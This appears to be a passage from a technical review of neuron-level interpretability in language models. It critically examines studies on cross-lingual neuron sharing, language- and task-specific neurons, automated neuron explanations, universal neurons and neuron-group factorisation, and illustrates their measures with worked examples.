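The best use of this baseline so far comes from Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*. For every token they record each neuron as 1 if its activation is above zero and as 0 otherwise. (In gated layers, their formula seems to refer to the gate alone, before the multiplication.) They then average these records over the sentence's $T$ tokens, giving later tokens more weight because attention has given them information about more of the sentence:

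$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,n_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{t}{1+2+\dots+T}.$$

In a sentence of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A neuron that is active on the second and fourth tokens gets a value of 0.6.

Huang and colleagues do this for $n$ sentences and their translations and compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other. The score is the share of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions:

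$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\bigl(c_{ii}>c_{ij}\ \text{and}\ c_{ii}>c_{ji}\ \text{for all}\ j\neq i\bigr).$$

Take three sentences with these invented similarities:

| | German 1 | German 2 | German 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| English 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| English 3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Only the first pair counts. The second pair doesn't because, although English 2 is closest to its translation, German 2, German 2 is closer to English 3 than to English 2. The score is therefore one third.

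Every wrong candidate is an unrelated sentence in the same language as the right one, so the score already includes the necessary control. With 100 sentences, chance would give about 0.5%. But like a rank correlation, the score doesn't measure the size of the effect.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the score averaged over layers was 84% for Italian and French, 73% for English and German, and 69% for French and Chinese. The French and Chinese score is the most informative because shared word pieces can hardly explain it. For Italian and Uyghur, the score was only 18%, still far above chance. The model probably processes Uyghur poorly and so fails to extract the meaning that would activate the same neurons.

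Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons are better for matching translations than the model's hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. They used larger collections of sentences, about 1,000 per language in FLORES-200 and up to 1,000 in Tatoeba. The table gives the percentage of sentences that Llama 3.1 8B matched with their English translations in both directions.

| Sentences | Hidden states | Active neurons |
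|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, 68 better-resourced languages | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| FLORES-200, 135 other languages | 41.0 | 42.2 |
| Tatoeba, better-resourced languages | 16.9 | 57.8 |
| Tatoeba, other languages | 10.1 | 32.5 |

On FLORES-200 the neurons are only slightly better than the hidden states, which makes sense because they compute their activations from those states. The gap on Tatoeba may be large because a few huge entries can dominate the cosine similarity between hidden states, whereas no neuron can contribute more than 1 to a token's record.

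The neurons' accuracy dropped from 87.1% on the other collection to 57.8% on Tatoeba. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Tatoeba's many similar sentences, which make the wrong candidates harder to reject. If they are right, active neurons identify a sentence's general topic better than its exact meaning. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the drop is only weak evidence for this. A stricter test would use wrong candidates with the same names and numbers as the right one, but the paper doesn't include one.

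Huang and colleagues mainly claim that the score predicts how well a model handles a language. Across nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, its correlation with accuracy on three multilingual tests averaged 0.956. This is weak evidence that shared neurons help the model, because more training data in a language would raise both the score and accuracy anyway. The correlation also isn't specific to neurons, since it averaged 0.936 for neurons and 0.939 for hidden states when they gave all tokens equal weight.

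### Neurons active in every language

Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, counted how many neurons a sentence shares with its translations, which a nearest match doesn't show. They gave several models the same input in ten languages and recorded which neurons had an activation above zero on the last token, where the model predicts its answer. For each input, they sorted neurons into four types: active in every language, in several, in exactly one, or in none.

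The number of languages in which a neuron was active depended on the task. On XNLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, 9.9% of neurons in BLOOMZ-7B were active in every language, 10.3% in several, 3.1% in one and 76.7% in none. When the model had to name a country's capital, far fewer were active in every language, and more were active in several or one.

If a random fifth of neurons were active in each language, only about one in ten million would be active in all ten, so a share of 9.9% is far above this naive chance level. But neurons that are active for every input would also count as shared. Wang, Haddow and colleagues could have revealed them by testing ten unrelated inputs, one in each language, but they don't report this control.

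They do find that almost no neuron keeps its type across all the inputs of a task. This doesn't rule out always-active neurons, because keeping the same type on every input is as strict a requirement as being active on every token of a text. Over the 348 items of the test on capitals, even a neuron that is nearly always active would probably change its type at least once.

The prompts could also explain some of the differences between tasks. The XNLI prompt ends with a question mark, while the capitals prompt ends with "is" in English and with other words in other languages. A shared punctuation mark may well activate more of the same neurons than different words do. A third task asks about a deliberately false claim supplied in the prompt. One version gives the claim in English whatever the language of the question, so all ten prompts share an English passage and wording isn't controlled.

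Shared vocabulary can't fully explain the overlap, though. Among neurons active in several languages, German shared about as many with Chinese as with French in the upper layers on the capitals task. On XNLI, it shared more with Russian than with French. If common word pieces were the main cause, German should have shared more neurons with French than with Chinese or Russian.

To find out which neurons matter, Wang, Haddow and colleagues set each type to zero. These are BLOOMZ-7B's accuracies on XNLI, where guessing would give about 33%:

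| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 51.1 |
| Active in every language | 9.9% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Active in several | 10.3% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Active in one | 3.1% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Active in none | 76.7% | 36.6 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15% | 53.1 | 41.8 | 50.4 |
| Random | 75% | 36.0 | 28.7 | 32.9 |

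The neurons active in every language are important, but the experiment doesn't show that they represent meaning. A model that misunderstood the statements but still gave one of the three permitted answers would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy was only 3.5%, so the model probably stopped giving any of those answers.

The random control also removes too few active neurons to be a fair comparison. At most 23.3% of neurons are active in any one language, so those active in every language make up at least 42% of that language's active neurons. A random 15% of the layer contains only about 15% of that language's active neurons. A fairer control would remove an equal number of active neurons with equally large contributions to the output. In the third task, even zeroing a random 5% of neurons lowered accuracy in Russian from 30.6% to 0.8%, while zeroing the neurons active in every language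 lowered it to 1.9%.

The neurons active in only one language seem unimportant partly because there are few of them. The 3.1% covers all the languages together, or about 0.3% of neurons for each. Zeroing the neurons that count as inactive brought English performance close to chance. BLOOMZ doesn't use ReLU, so those neurons still have small negative activations, which evidently matter when there are enough of them.

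### Neurons tied to one language

Other researchers look for neurons that respond to one language, whatever the text means. The usual method, LAPE (Tang et al., 2024), measures how often each neuron is active on text in different languages and selects those whose activity is concentrated in one. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested whether Llama 2 7B relies on these neurons. Le and Li set the neurons selected for English, Chinese or Vietnamese to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. No score fell by more than 1.2 percentage points, and some rose slightly.

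Le and Li propose choosing neurons by relevance instead. They estimate each neuron's relevance, meaning its share of the model's output score, by distributing that score backwards through the network. They then select the neurons whose relevance in one language is usually small but occasionally very large. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost when they zeroed these neurons, compared with zeroing the same number of random neurons.

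| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Relevant to Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevant to Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The neurons relevant to Vietnamese behave most like language-specific neurons, but removing them also lowers the model's English score by 10.6 points. The method fails for Chinese, since removing the supposedly Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score less than it lowers the score in either of the other languages, and less than removing random neurons does. Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive", which fits the Vietnamese set but not the Chinese one.

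In a larger reassessment, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters on sentences with the same content in Chinese and English. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much zeroing a neuron would change the model's prediction error. Removing the top-ranked neurons for Chinese hurt predictions of Chinese text significantly more than predictions of English text in all 17 models, but removing those for English hurt predictions of English significantly more in only five.

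This asymmetry depends on how one ranks the neurons. When Wu and colleagues ranked them by how much more active they were in one language than in the other, the effect was significant in seven of nine models for Chinese and in seven for English. They call this a reversal, but the equal counts suggest that the asymmetry disappeared. They used zero ablation and only 44 test sentences per language, and they suggest mean ablation as a further check.

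Their results with activity-based ranking seem to contradict the tiny effects of LAPE neurons in Llama 2. This could be because the tests differed. Wu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the next token of a Chinese or English sentence, while Le and Li mostly measured whether it picks the right option. Neurons that help a model produce correct Chinese could matter a lot for the first task and hardly at all for the second. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) supports this explanation. Changing such neurons' activations improved accuracy in languages with little training data by less than one percentage point, although earlier studies had found large effects on generated text.

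Some neurons that look language-specific may respond to simpler features of the text. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model for Persian, and found more neurons specific to Japanese than to any other language. English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. The Japanese neurons more likely respond to an unfamiliar script or to the tokens that stand for unknown characters, since it would be odd for a Persian model to specialise in Japanese.

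### Neurons selected by task

Tasks, like languages, might have their own neurons. Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *SEAP*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, divide tasks into five categories: programming, mathematics, common sense, reading comprehension and factual knowledge. They run example prompts from each category through a model and score every neuron. One version of the score is

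$$s_i=\sigma_i^2\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation across prompts and $w_i$ is its weight vector. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt scores zero, however large that activation is. The other version uses the average squared activation and so favours strong neurons, as GRIFFIN does. SEAP removes the lowest-scoring neurons and attention heads, and a small classifier chooses which of the five reduced models to use for a new prompt.

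After SEAP removed 20% of the model, Llama 2 7B averaged 58.5% on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 59.4% for the full model. With half removed, it averaged 47.0%. FLAP, an existing method that scores neurons the same way, averaged 35.3% at that level, close to the 33% or so expected from random guessing. Part of SEAP's advantage comes from how it divides the cuts between layers. When Liang and colleagues gave FLAP the same division, it reached 38.9%. The remaining gap of 8.1 points probably comes mostly from the example texts, because methods like FLAP usually choose neurons using general web or encyclopedia text.

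This gap doesn't show that each category needs its own neurons. SEAP's examples are questions and tasks like those in the tests, and any set of neurons chosen from such prompts might do better than one chosen from encyclopedia articles. SEAP doesn't compare its category-specific sets with a single set chosen from all five categories together. Such a set could perform competitively, since GRIFFIN's fixed set for news summaries did well.

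In a transfer experiment, Liang and colleagues chose neurons from one dataset and tested the reduced model on the others. The model generally kept more accuracy when the two datasets belonged to the same category, and neurons from a related dataset sometimes did as well as the target's own, so category matters as well as the individual dataset. But datasets in the same category also tend to share a format, which might explain some of this effect. For example, two of the three common-sense tests ask the model to choose the best continuation or solution from a short list.

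The mathematics tests could separate content from format. GSM8K and MathQA both contain math word problems, but GSM8K requires a written solution, while MathQA is multiple choice. ARC is also multiple choice but contains science questions. If neurons chosen from GSM8K preserved performance on MathQA better than neurons chosen from ARC did, content would matter more than format. Liang and colleagues ran these combinations but describe the results only in words.

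They varied the wording of their example prompts, which included plain questions, worked examples and step-by-step solutions. This makes it less likely that a category's neurons depend on one prompt template. But the categories still differ in vocabulary, since programs contain "return" and "def" whatever the template. The classifier can recognise a category from just the vectors at the start of the model, before the layers have done much processing, which suggests that the words alone are often enough to identify it.

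Their heat maps show similar patterns for datasets in the same category, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the columns are entries of the vector that enters the feed-forward layer, not neurons in its middle. One could test the neurons by writing the same questions in two formats, putting questions on different subjects into one format, and comparing how much the activated neurons overlap in each case. Translating the questions as well would control for their vocabulary.

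### Where in the model translations match

The depth at which translations activate similar neurons helps to distinguish meaning from wording. Huang and colleagues found that their matching score peaks in the middle layers and is lowest in the first and last. In the first layers, the vectors still mainly represent the words themselves, which differ between languages. The last layers have to produce the next token, which is different in German than in English.

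Findings on neurons tied to one language partly agree. In ParsBERT, these neurons are concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move the hidden state between language-specific regions and a region that several languages share, and only some of these neurons are themselves language-specific. However, Arora and colleagues found language-specific neurons throughout the model on a task of naming opposites in several languages, and no single neuron determined the output language.

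Translations matched best in the middle layers, whereas CoreInfer's topic clusters became clearer towards the last layers. Preparation for the next word probably explains the late clusters better than meaning alone does, since two English sports articles have many upcoming words in common but a sentence and its translation have almost none. If the clusters came from meaning alone, translations should also match well in the late layers. The comparison is rough, because CoreInfer's result is a map of whole articles and the translation result is a matching score for single sentences.

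The middle layers thus offer the best evidence that active neurons depend on content rather than wording. French sentences match their Chinese translations far too often there for shared words to be the main reason. It is still unclear whether the neurons represent the meaning of the whole sentence or only a mixture of its words' meanings. Researchers could test this by translating "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" and checking which translation each sentence matches at each layer.

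## Tests of whether a single neuron has one meaning

The match between French sentences and their Chinese translations is evidence about whole sets of active neurons, and a set can follow content closely even if no single neuron in it does. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and each of 50 topics activates its own random selection of 200. Two topics then share about 40 neurons, an overlap of 0.11, so a program given the 50 sets could easily identify the topic of a text. But each topic activates a fifth of the layer, so the average neuron responds to ten topics. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 neurons responds to exactly one topic is about one in six.

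The neurons identify the topic only in combination. If a text activates a given neuron, about ten of the 49 wrong topics would have activated it too. About two would have activated both neurons in a given pair, and usually none would have activated all four neurons in a given set of four. To find out whether a neuron has one meaning, researchers therefore have to study it on its own, by examining which texts activate it and what changing its activation does.

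### One neuron in four collections of text

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this method to BERT, an early transformer from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking an object, such as a business card, out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and given the neuron a misleading label.

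To see how common this is, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences from one collection. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron. Others contained the sentences with the highest values along a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of all 768 entries of BERT's vector. The rest contained random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which sets were random.

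| Set of ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 6.8 |
| Highest for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 6.9 |
| Random | 4 of 29 | 5.1 |

The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit.

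Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the vector space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. So the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster, which differs between collections. To test this, they compared the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are so low that clusters may explain only some of the effect.

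BERT also has a few associations between neurons and words that hold in all four collections. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The "neurons" in this study are entries of the vector that leaves BERT's last block, not neurons in the middle of a feed-forward layer. No nonlinear function acts on each of these entries separately, so there is less reason to expect them to differ from random directions. The warning about using a single collection also applies to feed-forward neurons, but the similarity between neurons and random directions may not.

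### Explanations written by GPT-4

Inspecting neurons by hand is too slow for a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 feed-forward neurons. GPT-4 first read the five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, together with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. It then received only the explanation and some excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

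$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. A prediction with a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activation. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and describes most of them as "not very interesting". A later audit counted about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total.

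A neuron with a low score may still have one meaning. GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern, or, as OpenAI points out, the neuron may respond to something that people have no word for. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's, though still poorly. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's responses to them. The average score of 0.15 is therefore a lower limit on what short explanations can achieve, and the highest achievable score is unknown.

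### Errors in the best explanations

A high score can also overstate how accurate an explanation is. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it.

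The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fit their explanation (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of what activated the neurons (the recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired the explanations with random neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a mention of Wednesday but not on a mention of Thursday. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

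The audit counts any activation above zero as a response, however weak. This lowers measured recall, since GPT-4 wrote its explanations to fit strong activations and had no chance to account for weak ones. The same rule raises measured precision, yet neurons still did not activate on more than a third of the examples.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The score reflects the error about 2001 only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The research group EleutherAI describes the same bias with a neuron-like unit that responds to the word "stop"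 in some contexts but not in others. An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad, but it can score well.

Combining neurons improved the predictions. Huang, Geiger and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the concept in an explanation from the activations of several neurons. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons that had similar explanations, and was 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. This is expected from the 50-topic example, because a few neurons that each respond to many topics can together identify a topic, whatever their individual labels.

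### What the strongest activations leave out

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on texts about tax law, 5 on texts about birdsong, and 0 on everything else. Tax law makes up 1% of the collection and birdsong makes up 10%. The neuron's strongest activations all come from tax law, so anyone who reads its top excerpts will label it "tax law", even though birdsong supplies five-sixths of its total activation.

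Scoring on five top excerpts and five random ones would hardly reveal the mistake. In 59% of cases none of the random excerpts is about birdsong, and the label "tax law" gets a perfect score of 1. If one of them is about birdsong, the score is still 0.95. Over the whole collection, the correlation is only 0.53. (These figures treat each excerpt as having a single activation.)

Real neurons can respond to different things at different strengths, at least in networks that process images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron that responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng also set the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time and measured how much accuracy and prediction error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for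 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Strong activations therefore matter more than average ones, but an explanation based only on the top few images ignores most of a neuron's effect.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a weighted list of up to ten concepts instead of a single one:

$$\hat a(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$. They fit the weights to activations over the whole range. In the invented example, the weights would be 10 for tax law and 5 for birdsong, and the correlation over the whole collection would rise from 0.53 to 1.

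Scoring over the whole range of activations penalises labels that fit only the peak and rewards descriptions with several parts. The drawback is that weak activations far outnumber strong ones, and some may just be interference from superposition that doesn't affect later layers. Oikarinen and Weng therefore also replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the network's errors change. A score of 1 means the errors don't change, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those of earlier methods.

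For language models, one of the scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, uses a similar approach. A model reads texts sampled from different levels of activation, with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. Texts with randomly highlighted tokens serve as the control.

### Changing a neuron to test its label

Even a perfect description of when a neuron is active wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron for the concept described. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has when the prompt mentions 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions, which together cover 27% of the explanations.

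They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way. But a neuron can fail this test even if it has a clear meaning. If 50 neurons each respond only to years and together determine the answer, changing one of them will have little effect.

Their tests on groups of neurons don't have this weakness. They ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations matched a concept, replaced the activations of the top few per cent, and compared the effect with that of replacing random neurons. On most tasks the effect was no larger, though for numbers it was somewhat larger. When they instead ranked neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept's own words, replacing the top neurons had a much larger effect in every case. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer does contain neurons that matter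 for these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor way to find them.

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) instead select neurons by their effect on the model's output. They average a model's internal vectors over 2,000 hateful comments, feed the result into GPT-2 large, and zero each neuron in turn to see how much the probabilities of hateful words change. They call the neurons with the largest effects the "concept neurons" for hate. This method can find neurons that matter for a concept, but it doesn't check what else they matter for. In the 50-topic layer, an average neuron would pass such a test for ten different concepts.

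### Neurons with clear roles

Some neurons do seem to have one job. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for them by comparing models that differ only in the random numbers at the start of training. If a neuron's behaviour were an accident of training, they reasoned, it would be unlikely to recur. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens in five such models and looked for each neuron's closest counterpart in the other four. Their measure is the excess correlation

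$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Bigr).$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, and $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$. The second term, $\bar\rho$, comes from repeating the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of model $m$. This is the control that the BERT study suggests, because it tests whether neurons match better than arbitrary directions do.

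Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size and has a much lower share.

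Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The other neurons' values before the nonlinearity are closer to a bell curve. Many universal neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, at least one activates more on tokens beginning with that letter. Others respond to negation, medical abstracts, places in Japan, or a comma in the previous token. Few of the very frequently active neurons are universal, so always-active neurons alone don't explain the recurrence across models.

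The study also found neurons with clear effects on the output. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, and another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening bracket. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium makes the model less certain of its prediction overall, while hardly favouring any word over another. Neurons that lower the probability of years are most often active when the next token is a year, perhaps because they temper predictions that are plausible but uncertain. Someone who labelled such a neuron by its input would call it a year detector, even though it makes years less likely. So a short label that describes the inputs that activate a neuron may not describe the neuron's effect on the output.

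A neuron that recurs across models may still have more than one meaning, because strong activations dominate the correlation used to match neurons. Two neurons can match well on a common word and still respond to different rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may explain why many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Conversely, a neuron with one clear meaning would fail their test if another model used several neurons to represent that meaning. They conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of a model's behaviour.

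*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed universal neurons through training in five GPT-2 small models. Most neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal later, especially in the deeper layers, and ablating them changed the models' predictions significantly. The neurons are therefore stable and useful, but these results don't show how many things each one responds to.

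### Automatic description in 2025 and 2026

BERT and GPT-2 are now old and small, but researchers have widely adopted and extended the method of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). More recent methods apply it to newer models and no longer assume that one explanation is enough.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several explanations. A language model reads the texts that activate the neuron most and lists every pattern that might explain the activations. It breaks the list into simple conditions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. The model rewrites the explanation for each group about five times, using the scores of all earlier versions as feedback. The table gives the ranges over four layers of each model.

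| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting improved the scores in every layer. But both versions give a neuron several explanations, so the gain doesn't show that several explanations predict a neuron's activations better than one. The scores also can't be compared with the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, because the models are different and NeuronScope's definition scores each explanation only on texts in its own group, which excludes texts that activate the neuron for other reasons.

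The number of meanings is also uncertain, because the first step deliberately lists every plausible pattern and one meaning could end up in two groups under different descriptions. In an example from the paper, one neuron has separate groups for causation and the use of prepositions, but a neuron that responds to phrases like "because of" might fit both. Running the method on neurons with a known role, such as those that respond to one word, would show how often it splits a single meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues describe neurons as increasingly polysemantic in deeper layers, but their counts don't rise with depth. In Llama, the counts are 5.1, 5.5, 4.7 and 4.5 from the earliest layer to the last.

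Other recent work still uses tests that favour the explanation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which interprets neurons from their weights, tests each explanation by instructing a language model to write 40 literal examples of it, which should activate the neuron, and 40 completely unrelated sentences, which should not. A neuron that responds to both tax law and birdsong would pass with the label "tax law" as long as none of the unrelated sentences mentioned birdsong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem by searching real text for whatever else activated the neuron.

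NeuronScope has a similar limitation, because it looks for meanings only among a neuron's strongest activations. Even five meanings per neuron could be too few if weaker activations in language models often have other causes, as they did for the ResNet-50 neuron that responded to both skiing and dogs.

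## Neuron groups and learned features compared with single neurons

Most neurons seem to respond to several things, so the unit with a single meaning may instead be a group of neurons that are active together, or a feature that a separate network learns from the model's activations. Researchers compare these units by checking whether people can recognise what activates them and whether the model's computation depends on them.

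### Neurons as keys and values

The case for the single neuron goes back to Geva and colleagues, who proposed that a neuron's incoming weights (its key) detect a pattern in the text and its outgoing vector (its value) predicts what usually follows that pattern. To test the first part, they sampled ten neurons from each of their model's 16 layers and found the 25 training passages on which each neuron was most active. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. Most patterns in the first nine layers were in wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while more of those in the higher layers were in content, such as passages about television programmes.

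But the students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so even a neuron's strongest activations usually had several causes. The study also did not test random directions as a control, and in BERT these produced patterns as often as neurons did.

To test the second part, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value $v_i$ by the output embedding matrix $E$, the weights that turn the model's final vector into a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

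$$p_i=\mathrm{softmax}(v_i\,E).$$

They then checked whether the most probable token was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but they matched up to 3.5% of the time in the top layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The link between key and value is therefore real, but it appeared in only a few neurons in this test.

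A layer's prediction also usually comes from a combination of neurons rather than from one. In every layer, for at least 68% of the test passages, the most probable token according to the layer's whole output was not the top token for any of its neurons.

### Splitting activations into groups

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, search for such combinations directly. They record a layer's activations in a table $A$ with one row per neuron and one column per token, then approximate it by the product of two smaller tables:

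$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group, which gives every neuron a weight. Each column of $Y$ lists how much each group contributes to one token's activations. These amounts can't be negative, so groups can be added but not subtracted. The weights in $Z$ can be negative because activations in gated layers often are. This method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

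Take four neurons, two groups and the words "court", "judge", "bread" and "baker", where the baker is on trial:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&0&2\\1&2&2&3\\0&0&3&3\\-1&-2&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\\0&3\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first group, about law, consists of neurons 1, 2 and, with a negative weight, 4. The second, about baking, consists of neurons 2 and 3. "Judge" uses two units of the law group, and "baker" uses one unit of each group. Neuron 2 belongs to both groups and has an activation of 2 on both "judge" and "bread", so it can't distinguish the two subjects by itself.

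Real tables are much larger, and the product only approximates them. A layer of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and Shafran and colleagues look for 100 to 400 groups. They start from random values, adjust $Z$ and $Y$ in turn to reduce the squared error, and keep only the largest weights in each group.

Neuron 2 also shows how these groups differ from the active set of a whole text. If the four words formed a text, neuron 2 would be among the two strongest neurons on every word, so CoreInfer's count would rank it first, although it reveals the least about the subject. An active set records only whether each neuron counts as active in one text. A group is found by comparing many tokens, gives its neurons weights, and is one of several that add up to a token's activations. The active set of a text can therefore mix many groups, and the active sets of two texts can overlap heavily because the texts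 share one large group, even if their other groups differ.

A table can have more than one factorisation. The example's table can also be reproduced exactly if the second group is (−2, 1, 3, 1) and every word uses the first group, in the amounts 1, 2, 1 and 2. In that factorisation, "bread" would be partly about law. Keeping few neurons per group favours the original solution but doesn't guarantee a unique one. One could check for other solutions by running the method from several random starts and comparing the groups.

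### What the groups detect and change

To test whether a group corresponds to a concept, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe the tokens that use the group most. It then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence they took the highest cosine similarity between the group's weights and the activations on any token. The score compares the averages for the two kinds of sentence:

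$$S=\log\frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}} .$$

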